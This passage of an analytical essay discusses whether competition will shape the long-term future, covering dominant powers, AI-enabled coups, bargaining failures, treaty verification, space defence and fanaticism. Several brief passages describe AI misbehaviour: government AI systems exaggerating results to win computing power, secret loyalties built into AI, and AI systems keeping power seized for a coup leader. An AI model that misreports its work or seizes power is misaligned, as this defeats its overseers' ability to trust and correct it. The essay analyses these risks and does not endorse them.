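Whether a dominant regime could fix its values permanently depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first decade, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the regime has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, which is more than 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. The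 last chance to prevent permanent rule may therefore come long before anyone has the technology to make it permanent.

### Competition inside a dominant power

A state without foreign rivals still contains ministries, firms, factions and AI systems that compete for resources. This competition could change the state's values in the same way as competition between states.

Davidson describes how a winning coalition might break up. In one example, 100 people have equal wealth, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Once the 49 no longer matter, 26 of the 51 could form a new bloc and outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. If people foresaw this, they might never form the first bloc. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the coalition together, and a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. A union of independent states would be more vulnerable to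 such splits than a single state with one army.

AI systems inside the government could also compete for computing power. Suppose the treasury gives more of it to departments whose systems report good results, and a few systems learn to exaggerate. If exaggeration raises a system's growth by 1 per cent a year, the formula from the simple model implies that exaggerating systems would go from 1 per cent of the total to half in about 460 years, a short time for an institution meant to last a million years. But if the government resets every system to the same original each year, the exaggerating systems lose what they learned and the process starts over.

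A reset also erases useful knowledge, so the government has to let some systems keep learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less experienced copies should approve each insight or design that a research system produces. This would slow research, but a dominant power could accept the delay because, unlike the careful power that fell behind its reckless rival, it has no rival to fall behind.

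Firms pose a different problem, because a democracy that became dominant would probably keep private companies, and some would grow at the expense of others. This need not change the state's values, because a society that sets up markets for its own purposes can still change the rules, as Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future allows. But a company might grow large enough to write the rules itself. A dominant state that wanted to keep its values would have to prevent this in every generation, because a single failure would be enough to lose them.

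People who disagreed with the regime could threaten it too. Finnveden and colleagues think the regime would need to stop them from building weapons that could match its own or destroy it everywhere at once, and from leaving to found a rival power in space. In the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch each person full time. They estimate that the computing power for this would cost about $10 an hour at 2022 prices, or $88,000 a year per person, far more than most people earn. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, so ten years later the yearly cost per person might be anywhere from about $300 to $15,000. If AI also made the world much richer, this surveillance would take a small share of output.

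Distance might be harder to overcome, because messages to other galaxies would take millions of years and a singleton couldn't command its settlements there. Finnveden and colleagues answer that each expedition could carry the same stored values, along with rules for settling differences when two branches met. This is reasonable if every branch keeps checking itself against the original values, but a single branch that stopped could become a competitor.

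Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. No ruler on Earth could prevent that competition, so no one's values are likely to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to upset a stable order, and they also put the first meeting billions of years away. This makes stagnation risky, since a regime that had halted its technology to protect its doctrine might face neighbours who had not. But a billion years is long enough for an enormous amount of good or harm, so people today still have reason to care who rules until then.

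Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover matter more for the present. He wrote in 2022 that he thought permanent rule could arise only if a single AI system rapidly outgrew all of humanity, which he considered unlikely. Expectations have since shifted. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his own argument, gives a more than one-in-three chance that a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability will begin within ten years. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year, and describes AI speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop. Faster progress makes a decisive lead more likely, but several companies might speed up together. The growth example also shows that a lead can bring dominance without a sudden leap if it lasts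 for a couple of decades.

### Who would hold the power

If a singleton did form, the winner of the competition would pass on the values it had inherited. It would have the traits that help in a race, but it might believe in free speech or in punishing heretics. MacAskill imagines that America's founders could end up shaping the distant future in this way, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds institutions that enforce liberal ideas.

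The culture of the winning country would matter much less if a few people inside it took control. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects could use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. Until now, every dictator has needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems could replace them. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

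A coup could also help a country become dominant. Davidson doubts that the United States would outgrow the rest of the world, mainly because its companies would keep selling technology abroad and many Americans would dislike impoverishing friendly democracies. A small group that used obedient AI to run the government and the economy could ignore both the companies and the public. A group that had already seized power at home may therefore be the most able to turn a national lead into world rule.

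Such people are unlikely to be a random sample of the population. MacAskill thinks dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to a moral argument he dislikes. Fanatics have often come to power by force, as Lenin and Mao did, and Hitler tried a coup before he won votes. But Althaus and colleagues think fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup with AI, since AI could make a coup possible with little bloodshed and so tempt people who would never start a civil war. They worry more about what would happen if a fanatic succeeded, because a fanatic with absolute power might cause orders of magnitude more suffering than an ordinary usurper who kept some humility.

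A coup leader might not stay in control either. A reader points out in a comment on *AI-enabled coups* that the leader would have to trust his AI systems to seize power for him, and could hardly have them checked by the people he was plotting against. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

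## Whether agreements or strong defences would end selection

Competition could also stop while several powers survive. Assadi thinks this could happen if they bind themselves through strong agreements, or if defence becomes so easy that each can ignore the others. Peace alone would not be enough, because two countries that never fight can still grow at different speeds, which makes the slower one's values rarer.

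### Why rivals miss bargains that suit both

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting. Assadi's explanation of why they often fail to do so comes from a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war that would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger country and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. Both would be better off accepting any division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70. If they dispute something indivisible, such as a throne, they could hold a lottery with the same odds instead of fighting.

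Hidden information can make such a deal impossible. Suppose the stronger country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. War is now worth 80 to it, but its rival still believes the old odds and will concede at most 70. Showing the weapon would help the rival defend against it, and announcing it would convince nobody, since a country without one could say the same. Assadi gives the example of American nuclear forces. The United States would find it hard to prove to an enemy that enough of them would survive a surprise attack without also helping it find them.

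Countries also struggle to commit to agreements. Suppose a territory is worth 100, a war over it costs each side 10, and both sides know the stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If they divide the territory 60–40, the extra land raises the stronger country's chance of winning a later war for the whole territory to 85 per cent. That war would be worth 75 to it, so it demands more, leaving the weaker country with between 5 and 25. The weaker country can expect 30 from fighting at the start, so it fights then. Companies avoid this problem because courts enforce their contracts, but no court can reliably enforce an agreement against a powerful state.

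Selection makes the trap worse. If the stronger country also grows 1 per cent a year faster, the balance of strength moves from 60–40 to about 80–20 in a century. If the two renegotiated whenever that balance changed, the weaker country's values would lose influence even without a war. An agreement ends selection only if the parties keep to it even when one could gain by breaking it, or if it limits whatever makes them grow at different rates.

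### What AI might change

Better technology could reduce how much rivals hide from each other. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. A government might one day use them to show how strong it is while keeping its weapons secret. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could show how determined a leader is. AI advisers could also correct plain misjudgement, such as some leaders' belief in 1914 that they were starting a short, limited war.

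Escrow could help prevent broken promises. Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed that countries signing a climate treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat, and Assadi suggests doing the same for peace treaties. In the example, the stronger country gains 15 by attacking after the deal, because war is worth 75 to it and it already holds 60. A deposit of more than 15 would remove the incentive to attack. Cryptographic escrow services can already do this without a trusted person holding the money, although their main customers so far are criminals such as ransomware gangs. But the deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating, and losing any deposit would matter little to a power that could gain lasting control of the world.

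Rivals might instead work together to build "treaty bots", an idea suggested by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. These robots would enforce an agreement on their own, even if the governments that made them later changed their minds. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the robots. Assadi doubts that this would be easy, citing a programming competition as evidence.

The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write code that looks honest to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on a problem about inspecting warheads. A detector would compare measurements of an object that a country said was a warhead with a trusted reference, and report only "yes" or "no" so that inspectors learned nothing about the design. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared,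 so an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. The trick might have failed in a programming language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. Even then, the two sides could prove that a program met its specification but misunderstand what the specification allowed.

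MacAskill describes a more ambitious version in Forethought's essay on path-dependence. Two countries could agree that every military and police AI in both of them would be loyal to the treaty, and keep copies of the original system to check later ones for drift. If either government ordered its forces to break the treaty, they would refuse. Each country would need to verify the loyalties of the other's systems, which MacAskill thinks would be possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's values from its internal workings. He expects some such treaties to appeal to both sides because they would avoid war and economic conflict.

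Some writers go further and expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Anyone confident of that should think an evolutionary future very unlikely. Assadi thinks it is too early to be sure that technology will favour transparency over deception. If future systems are larger versions of today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little more about their intentions than a brain scan reveals about a person's, although powerful systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to read. His caution seems right, because inspectors and cheats will both have better tools.

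Promises that cannot be broken can also cause wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two such systems competing for the same resource. Each locks its successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. Verifying the other's commitment takes time, so each learns too late that the demands add up to 120 per cent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers a remedy that changes how rivals fight but leaves their demands alone. Two AI systems could agree in advance that if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and accept the result. In the example with the disputed territory, a simulated war is worth an average of 60 to one country and 40 to the other, compared with 50 and 30 for a real war. But a less destructive war makes it less risky to be greedy, so each side will want proof that the other has not raised its demands because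 of the arrangement. The Center expects advanced systems to find such arrangements by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out.

Simulated war would save lives and resources, but it would not end selection, because the stronger side would still win more often. Most of these tools likewise make it easier to reach a bargain that reflects each side's power. Only a treaty whose enforcers outlast a change in power would keep the weaker side's values from becoming less common.

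Wealth may make such treaties more attractive. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose someone with twice the minimum needed to live can take a gamble that will either double their wealth or reduce it to the minimum. On that assumption, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent. For someone with ten times the minimum, the chance must be above 77 per cent, and for someone with a thousand times, above 91 per cent. Rich rulers should therefore be harder to tempt into war. Assadi points out that this depends on a fact about human psychology that may not hold for future decision-makers, and rulers with insatiable aims would never feel they had enough.

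### What people have agreed so far

People can sometimes manage a shared resource without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing, so they limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, spaced so they wouldn't interfere with each other. The licensed fishers drew lots for their starting spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They did the monitoring themselves, which must have been fairly easy, since anyone who took another fisher's spot would be caught when its rightful user arrived. Assadi takes the case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who collected many like it.

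Governments have managed something similar on a larger scale, as when they restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Their institutions usually rely more on rewards than on force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withdraws its help from those it catches trying to build bombs in breach of their treaty obligations. AI differs from all these cases because it is not possible to see who is cheating, and a cheater could gain world dominance.

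By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of accidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue by late September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to hold the dialogue regularly, with another session in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)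 noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed to launch no major military operation without human involvement. Keeping a person in the decision takes time, so competition would erode this practice unless both sides kept to it. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It would be hard to tell from abroad whether an officer had weighed a strike or simply followed a machine's instruction.

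Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. His government had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week.

AI companies have made promises too. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's development, and said that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Either company can reverse its decision. In the same month Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take aggressive action together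 because they see AI as a competitive asset.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's four aims for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of criminals. Independent checks would matter most for ending competition, because a limit that nobody can verify will not hold for long. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary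 of a Politico report, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

None of these steps requires a government to limit what it builds, and none includes inspections or penalties. They could still be useful, because a channel for reporting accidents gives officials practice in telling each other the truth. But a pact that stopped selection would have to limit how fast rivals grow or what they may take, and no government has publicly offered to negotiate one.

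### Whether stars would be easy to hold

Strong defences would make such a pact unnecessary. Assadi's historical example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. The sea protected the islanders while farmers were taking over the mainland, so their way of life didn't need to be competitive until ships could reach them.

Defensive advantages have usually been temporary. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. Defence would end selection only if it stayed strong until technology stopped improving and remained strong afterwards.

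MacAskill thinks that settled star systems could plausibly meet this condition. Distance is one reason to agree, since the nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away. A kilogram travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as a three-megaton bomb. An invader has to supply that energy for every kilogram it sends and then slow down on arrival, while the defenders can use the whole output of a star against it. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe should also put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach.

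The same energy could help an attacker who only wants to destroy, since a projectile doesn't have to slow down. One fired from ten light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only five weeks after the light from its launch. An attacker who could easily destroy inhabited planets might be able to extort what they couldn't capture. Carlsmith distrusts confident predictions about war in space and also doubts that competitiveness forms a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land, so defences that stop one kind of attacker may fail against another.

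If star systems are easy to hold, whoever gets them first can keep them, and the values of the people alive at that time could matter for billions of years. MacAskill considers several ways to divide the stars. They could go to whoever can launch first ("finders keepers"), or to whoever is richest at the time if they are auctioned. Governments could also design a fairer procedure, but any mistake in it would be hard to undo. Nobody would have to sell their stars, but trade might move some to new owners later, and patient owners would tend to accumulate them.

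This moment could come soon after AI speeds up technology. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy within reach. Each craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build factories at its destination, along with a radio telescope array to receive further instructions from home.

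Strong defences would also protect fanatics. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If an auction gave Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan 0.5 per cent of them, their share of world output, they would own at least 500 million star systems that nobody else could enter. North Korea's missiles already keep foreign armies away from its prison camps, and perfect defences would give every ruler the same protection.

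### The chance that every exit fails

Assadi combines the three exits into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

$$P(\text{evolutionary future})\ge P(\text{no world government})\times P(\text{no strong coordination}\mid\text{no world government})\times P(\text{no strong defence}\mid\text{neither})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". He does not argue for particular numbers. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 70 per cent chance that strong coordination then fails, and a 50 per cent chance that defence is also too weak. The bound is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25 per cent. The 0.7 for no world government is close to what the Metaculus forecasts of a singleton imply, but the other two figures are guesses.

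Dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. Someone who gave all three exits the same chance of failing would have to put it at about 21 per cent or less to get the bound below 1 per cent. They would have to be nearly 80 per cent sure that each exit would work even if the others had failed.

The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is certain once all the exits have failed. Competition might instead leave a few values unharmed, as the examples of patient endowments and space probes suggest. If the chance of an evolutionary future without any exit is 60 per cent, the result falls from 25 to about 15 per cent. Assadi also says that anyone who expects humanity to die out first, or uncontrolled AI to seize power, should reduce the figure. A 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe lowers it from 25 to 22 per cent.

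However, a way out of selection can exist without anybody using it. A world government could let competition run, or it could rule for a million years and then break up into rival states. Either would leave most of the future to selection, so the formula gives a minimum.

The three probabilities also depend on each other. If attack became much easier than defence, one power might conquer the rest and form a world government. If defence became much easier, nobody would need a world government. Unchecked competition is therefore most likely between these extremes, where powers have reason to fear attack but none can conquer all the others.

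The probability of a world government is especially hard to estimate, because one could arise from a source nobody is watching. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether a single state would soon rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires. Assadi points out that this comparison would have missed the rise of Islam. A new ideology might unite the world just as unexpectedly, and its doctrine would then matter a great deal.

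### The cost of stopping competition

Ending competition might be worse than letting it continue. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian government ruling the whole world would have no foreign country to make it look bad, and could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because leaders who want to stay in power could follow the rule "Avoid all change" instead of judging which changes are dangerous.

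Hanson has a different worry, that a world government might keep getting worse for as long as it lasted. Organisms age, and firms, legal codes and software also tend to decay as they get older. Ordinarily a rival replaces a firm that has decayed too far, but a world government would have no rival. The analogy is suggestive, but some old institutions have reformed themselves, and a world government could preserve competition among the cities, companies and schools beneath it.

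Carlsmith wants limits on locust-like values, but he also fears the guardians who would enforce them. He compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Any power that can stop dangerous rivals from growing up can also stop harmless ones. People who argue for more control also tend to picture the version they would design themselves, but they may get a tyranny, or just a monopoly that suppresses newcomers and stops learning.

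He also isn't sure such control is possible. A power that had stopped competition abroad would still face it among its own departments and machines. It would have to contain that competition without forbidding all growth and discovery, since forbidding them would remove much of what made the future worth protecting.

These objections are stronger against a single world government than against narrow agreements. Two powers that banned locust-like settlers, or divided the stars in advance, could otherwise leave each other alone, and each would remain an example of a different way to live. Assadi himself suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising to promote than world government. But a narrow pact would also leave a cruel government free to be cruel at home. When an audience member told Carlsmith that his conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do with markets,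 he more or less agreed and said that the true answer is sometimes boring.

### Early and late agreements

An agreement can protect only values that still have supporters when the parties sign it. Suppose the holders of some value start with 10 per cent of the world's resources, and their resources grow more slowly than everyone else's. The table uses the formula from the simple model to show their share when competition stops.

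| Competition stops after | Share left if they grow 1% a year more slowly | Share left if they grow 10% a year more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 100 years | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 500 years | 0.07% | practically nothing |

If the parties then divide the future according to their strength, each group permanently keeps roughly the share shown in the table. By the time a world conference about farming was possible, for example, hardly any foragers were left to attend, and most of the farmers there would have seen nothing wrong with farming. A late agreement can still help people who have only postponed pursuing what they care about, but it does nothing for values that the survivors have forgotten or never held.

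Delay matters more when growth is rapid. At a 10 per cent disadvantage, the group in the table loses more by waiting 20 years than it would by waiting a century at 1 per cent. AI could produce gaps of that size, so agreements would have to come during the AI transition or soon after it to preserve most of today's variety of values, including fanatical ones.

The early years are also when agreement is hardest. Nobody can yet verify what another country's AI systems will do, governments still hope to win outright, and people have had little time to think about what they would want to make permanent. A treaty signed in haste might lock in a mistake for as long as its enforcers lasted.

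A short treaty would carry less of that risk. MacAskill's point that rulers can use ten years of security to prepare for the next twenty also applies to agreements. Two powers might freeze their claims in space for a decade, spend part of that time learning to inspect each other's AI systems, and then decide whether to renew. If the inspections failed, both would have lost ten years of expansion without falling behind the other.

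## Reducing fanaticism or building coordination

People who want to improve the distant future could spend their limited money and staff on making fanatics less likely to be in charge when competition stops. Or they could spend them on coordination, through treaties, verification and defences, so that competition stops while today's values still have supporters. A small model shows that the choice isn't obvious even if selection is strong, although strong selection seems to favour coordination because present-day fanaticism makes no difference if competition never stops.

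### A model of the choice

Let *p* be the chance that something halts selection during the AI transition or soon after, and let *f* be the chance that fanatical values are then the ones that last. A good halted future has value *G*, and a fanatical one does harm *B*. Continued competition has value *E*, whatever anyone believes today. The expected value of the future is

$$V=p\,[(1-f)G-fB]+(1-p)E$$

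The sceptic's argument applies to the last term, which does not contain *f*. Fanaticism matters only through the first term, and it matters more as *p* grows.

For illustration, let *G* be 1, *B* 5 and *E* 0.3, with *p* at 50 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent. A halted future is then worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7 on average. Cutting *f* by one percentage point adds *p*(*G* + *B*)/100, or 0.03. Raising *p* by one point shifts one percentage point of probability from a future worth 0.3 to one worth 0.7, which adds 0.004. The cut in fanaticism therefore adds 7.5 times as much value.

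| *p* | *f* | Gain from cutting *f* by one point | Gain from raising *p* by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.030 | −0.002 |

Even if selection has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, the cut in *f* is worth 1.5 times as much. In the last row, a future in which selection halts is worth 0.1, less than one in which competition continues, so halting selection does harm. The same is true whenever *f* is above about 12 per cent.

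Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the results depend heavily on *B*. If *B* is 1, the ratio falls from 7.5 to 1.7, and if *B* is 100, halting selection does harm as soon as *f* exceeds 0.7 per cent. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness, once we allow for moral uncertainty. On those weights, a *B* of 5 describes a fanatical future with roughly as much suffering as the good future has happiness. A regime that spent a thousandth of its resources on punishing heretics would probably do far less harm than that.

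The comparison also depends on *E*, the value of continued competition, which could be negative if competition filled the world with suffering digital workers. If *E* were −0.5 and *p* were 10 per cent, raising *p* by one percentage point would be worth twice as much as cutting *f* by one point.

Percentage points are also a poor measure of effort. Cutting *f* from 5 to 4 per cent removes a fifth of the danger, while raising *p* from 50 to 51 per cent removes only a fiftieth of the chance that competition continues. Suppose the same budget could remove a tenth of the danger or a tenth of that chance. If *p* is 50 per cent, reducing fanaticism would add 0.015 and building coordination would add 0.02. If *p* is 10 per cent, reducing fanaticism would add 0.003 and building coordination would add 0.036, twelve times as much.

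MacAskill meets the same difficulty when he compares preventing catastrophe with improving the future if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and its future would then be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of the best future's value, while making the future ideal if humanity survives would gain 72 per cent. Yet he puts the two only "in the same ballpark", because nobody knows how much our efforts can improve that future.

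### How fanaticism wrecks bargains

The model treats *p* and *f* as independent, but fanatics make agreements harder to reach. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism worsens four of five common causes of war. The exception is hidden information about each side's strength and resolve, which they think fanaticism hardly affects.

In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, the stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and both sides gain from any division that gives it between 50 and 70. If the weaker country's leaders believe that God will give them a 70 per cent chance of victory, they value fighting at 60 after subtracting war costs of 10, and will accept nothing less. The stronger country still wants at least 50, so the demands total 110 and no division satisfies both. ISIS went to war with an annual budget of perhaps $2 billion against a coalition backed by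 the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its armed forces.

Sacred values can rule out a deal even when both sides judge the odds correctly. If the weaker country regards the whole territory as holy, it will see giving up any of it as a betrayal, and offering money can make matters worse. Jerusalem's Temple Mount is the holiest site in Judaism, and the mosque on top of it is the third holiest in Islam. Leaders who compromise over holy land may be killed for it. Egyptian Islamists killed Anwar Sadat in 1981 after he made peace with Israel, and a Jewish extremist killed the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995.

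An autocrat can start a war without risking his own life while others suffer, and fanatics in power almost always set up an autocracy. Sometimes ordinary people want the war too. For example, tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries travelled to Syria to join ISIS.

Distrust of fanatics' promises can also lead to war. In Althaus and colleagues' example, Finland refused to give territory to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected further demands. Hatred can also narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. If each government in the territorial dispute counted the other's war losses of 10 as a gain for itself, that gain would cancel out its own losses, and only a 60–40 division would be acceptable to both. Any stronger hatred would rule out that deal too.

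Fanatics may be just as hard to deal with after competition stops. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to build a society that is both blissful and wise. The Nazis aimed to eliminate the Jews, so no such compromise was possible with them. Many fanatics also object to what other people do far away, such as how they dress or pray, so giving each group its own stars would not satisfy them.

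This reasoning is convincing for governments that fanatics already run, but it explains much less about why agreeing on AI is hard now. Althaus and colleagues describe China's government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and the three clearly fanatical states on their list are far behind in AI. American and Chinese leaders have trouble with AI treaties mainly because each side wants to win and neither can inspect the other. Ideological enemies have also reached narrow agreements before, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sacred values aren't unique to fanatics, since most of the men who fought ISIS at Kudilah also held some.

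But a leading power could become fanatical quickly. In Germany, the Communists and Nazis together won 13 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 56 per cent in 1933, and each party's violence helped the other recruit. If something similar happened in a country with advanced AI, both *f* and *p* would get worse. If each one-point cut in *f* also raised *p* by two points, then with *p* at 10 per cent, the cut would add about 0.015 instead of 0.006.

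International conflict also produces fanatics. Althaus and colleagues crudely count more than 70 per cent of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 as having taken place during great-power conflicts or resulted directly from them. The United States armed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan to weaken the Soviet Union, and some of them later formed the Taliban and al-Qaida. A treaty that eased rivalry between the United States and China might therefore reduce fanaticism even without efforts to promote tolerance. The terms matter, though, since Chamberlain's concessions did not restrain Hitler and trade with Russia did not make its government liberal.

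### Fanatics and conquerors

Some critics think fanaticism is the wrong target because people have committed enormous atrocities without much ideology. The Mongols wanted an empire and mostly tolerated their subjects' religions. European colonisers wanted land and labour. On this view, people often use ideology to justify wars that ambition and unequal power would have caused anyway, so the remedy is to keep anyone from becoming too powerful, whatever they believe.

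Althaus and colleagues attribute 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones. But the starting date matters, because it excludes the Mongol conquests and most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades. Each of those trades killed more than 15 million people, and greed was an obvious motive for both.

Defenders of the focus on fanaticism reply that even Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had granted him the world and treated anyone who disagreed as an enemy, but this is a weak reply given how tolerant his empire was. Their argument about the future is stronger. A conqueror who wants land or tribute can be bought off and has no reason to make anyone suffer forever, whereas someone who thinks heretics deserve eternal pain wants the pain itself and would not accept payment instead.

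The two sides also disagree about unequal power. Wars between equals can be long and destructive, and there were few wars between states when the United States was most dominant, from about 1990 to 2015. A dominant power with decent values might therefore be safer than several rivals. The critics answer that its values can drift, and that others can correct a power that has gone bad only if they have kept some power of their own.

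We can't tell from history whether a fanatical or an indifferent ruler would do more harm with advanced AI. Fanatics' motives make them more worrying, since deliberate cruelty can produce a great deal of suffering with few resources. But an indifferent conqueror could also cause suffering on a huge scale if that suffering made his digital workers more productive. It makes sense to count both kinds of victor in *f*, each with its own *B*. Measures that stop anyone from seizing absolute power would then have an advantage over campaigns against extremism, because they would work against both.

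### How long depolarisation lasts

Researchers have tested many ways to make political opponents dislike each other less, mostly in the United States. Partisan dislike is much milder than fanaticism, but these experiments are the best available evidence on whether a deliberate programme can change such feelings.

In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues chose 25 methods from 252 proposals and tested them on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three reduced animosity towards the other party, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The most effective was a video of British people with opposing politics getting to know each other. Only six methods reduced support for undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for partisan violence, by at most 2.8 points.

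Reducing animosity toward political opponents did not reliably reduce support for undemocratic practices. Three of the four methods that increased such support had also reduced animosity. A video about the collapse of democracy in other countries reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3. The methods that reduced support for violence corrected exaggerated beliefs about the other side or showed politicians endorsing democratic rules.

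About two weeks later, the methods that had worked kept 32 per cent of their effect on animosity, 53 per cent on support for violence and 7 per cent on support for undemocratic practices. In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood combined 77 treatments from 25 studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of that effect disappeared within a week, leaving a little over one point.

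Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood then tried combining treatments, with 3,500 respondents, and repeating them, with over 5,000. Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. Some effects do last longer. Three short treatments spread over a week have reduced animosity for at least a month, but that is short compared with the decades an AI transition might take.

Conversation has similar limits. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans to talk about their idea of a perfect day. The talks reversed about two decades of growing dislike, but the effect was gone within three months. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, most of the benefits of a ten-minute discussion also faded quickly, although participants were still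 more willing to talk to opponents two to three weeks later.

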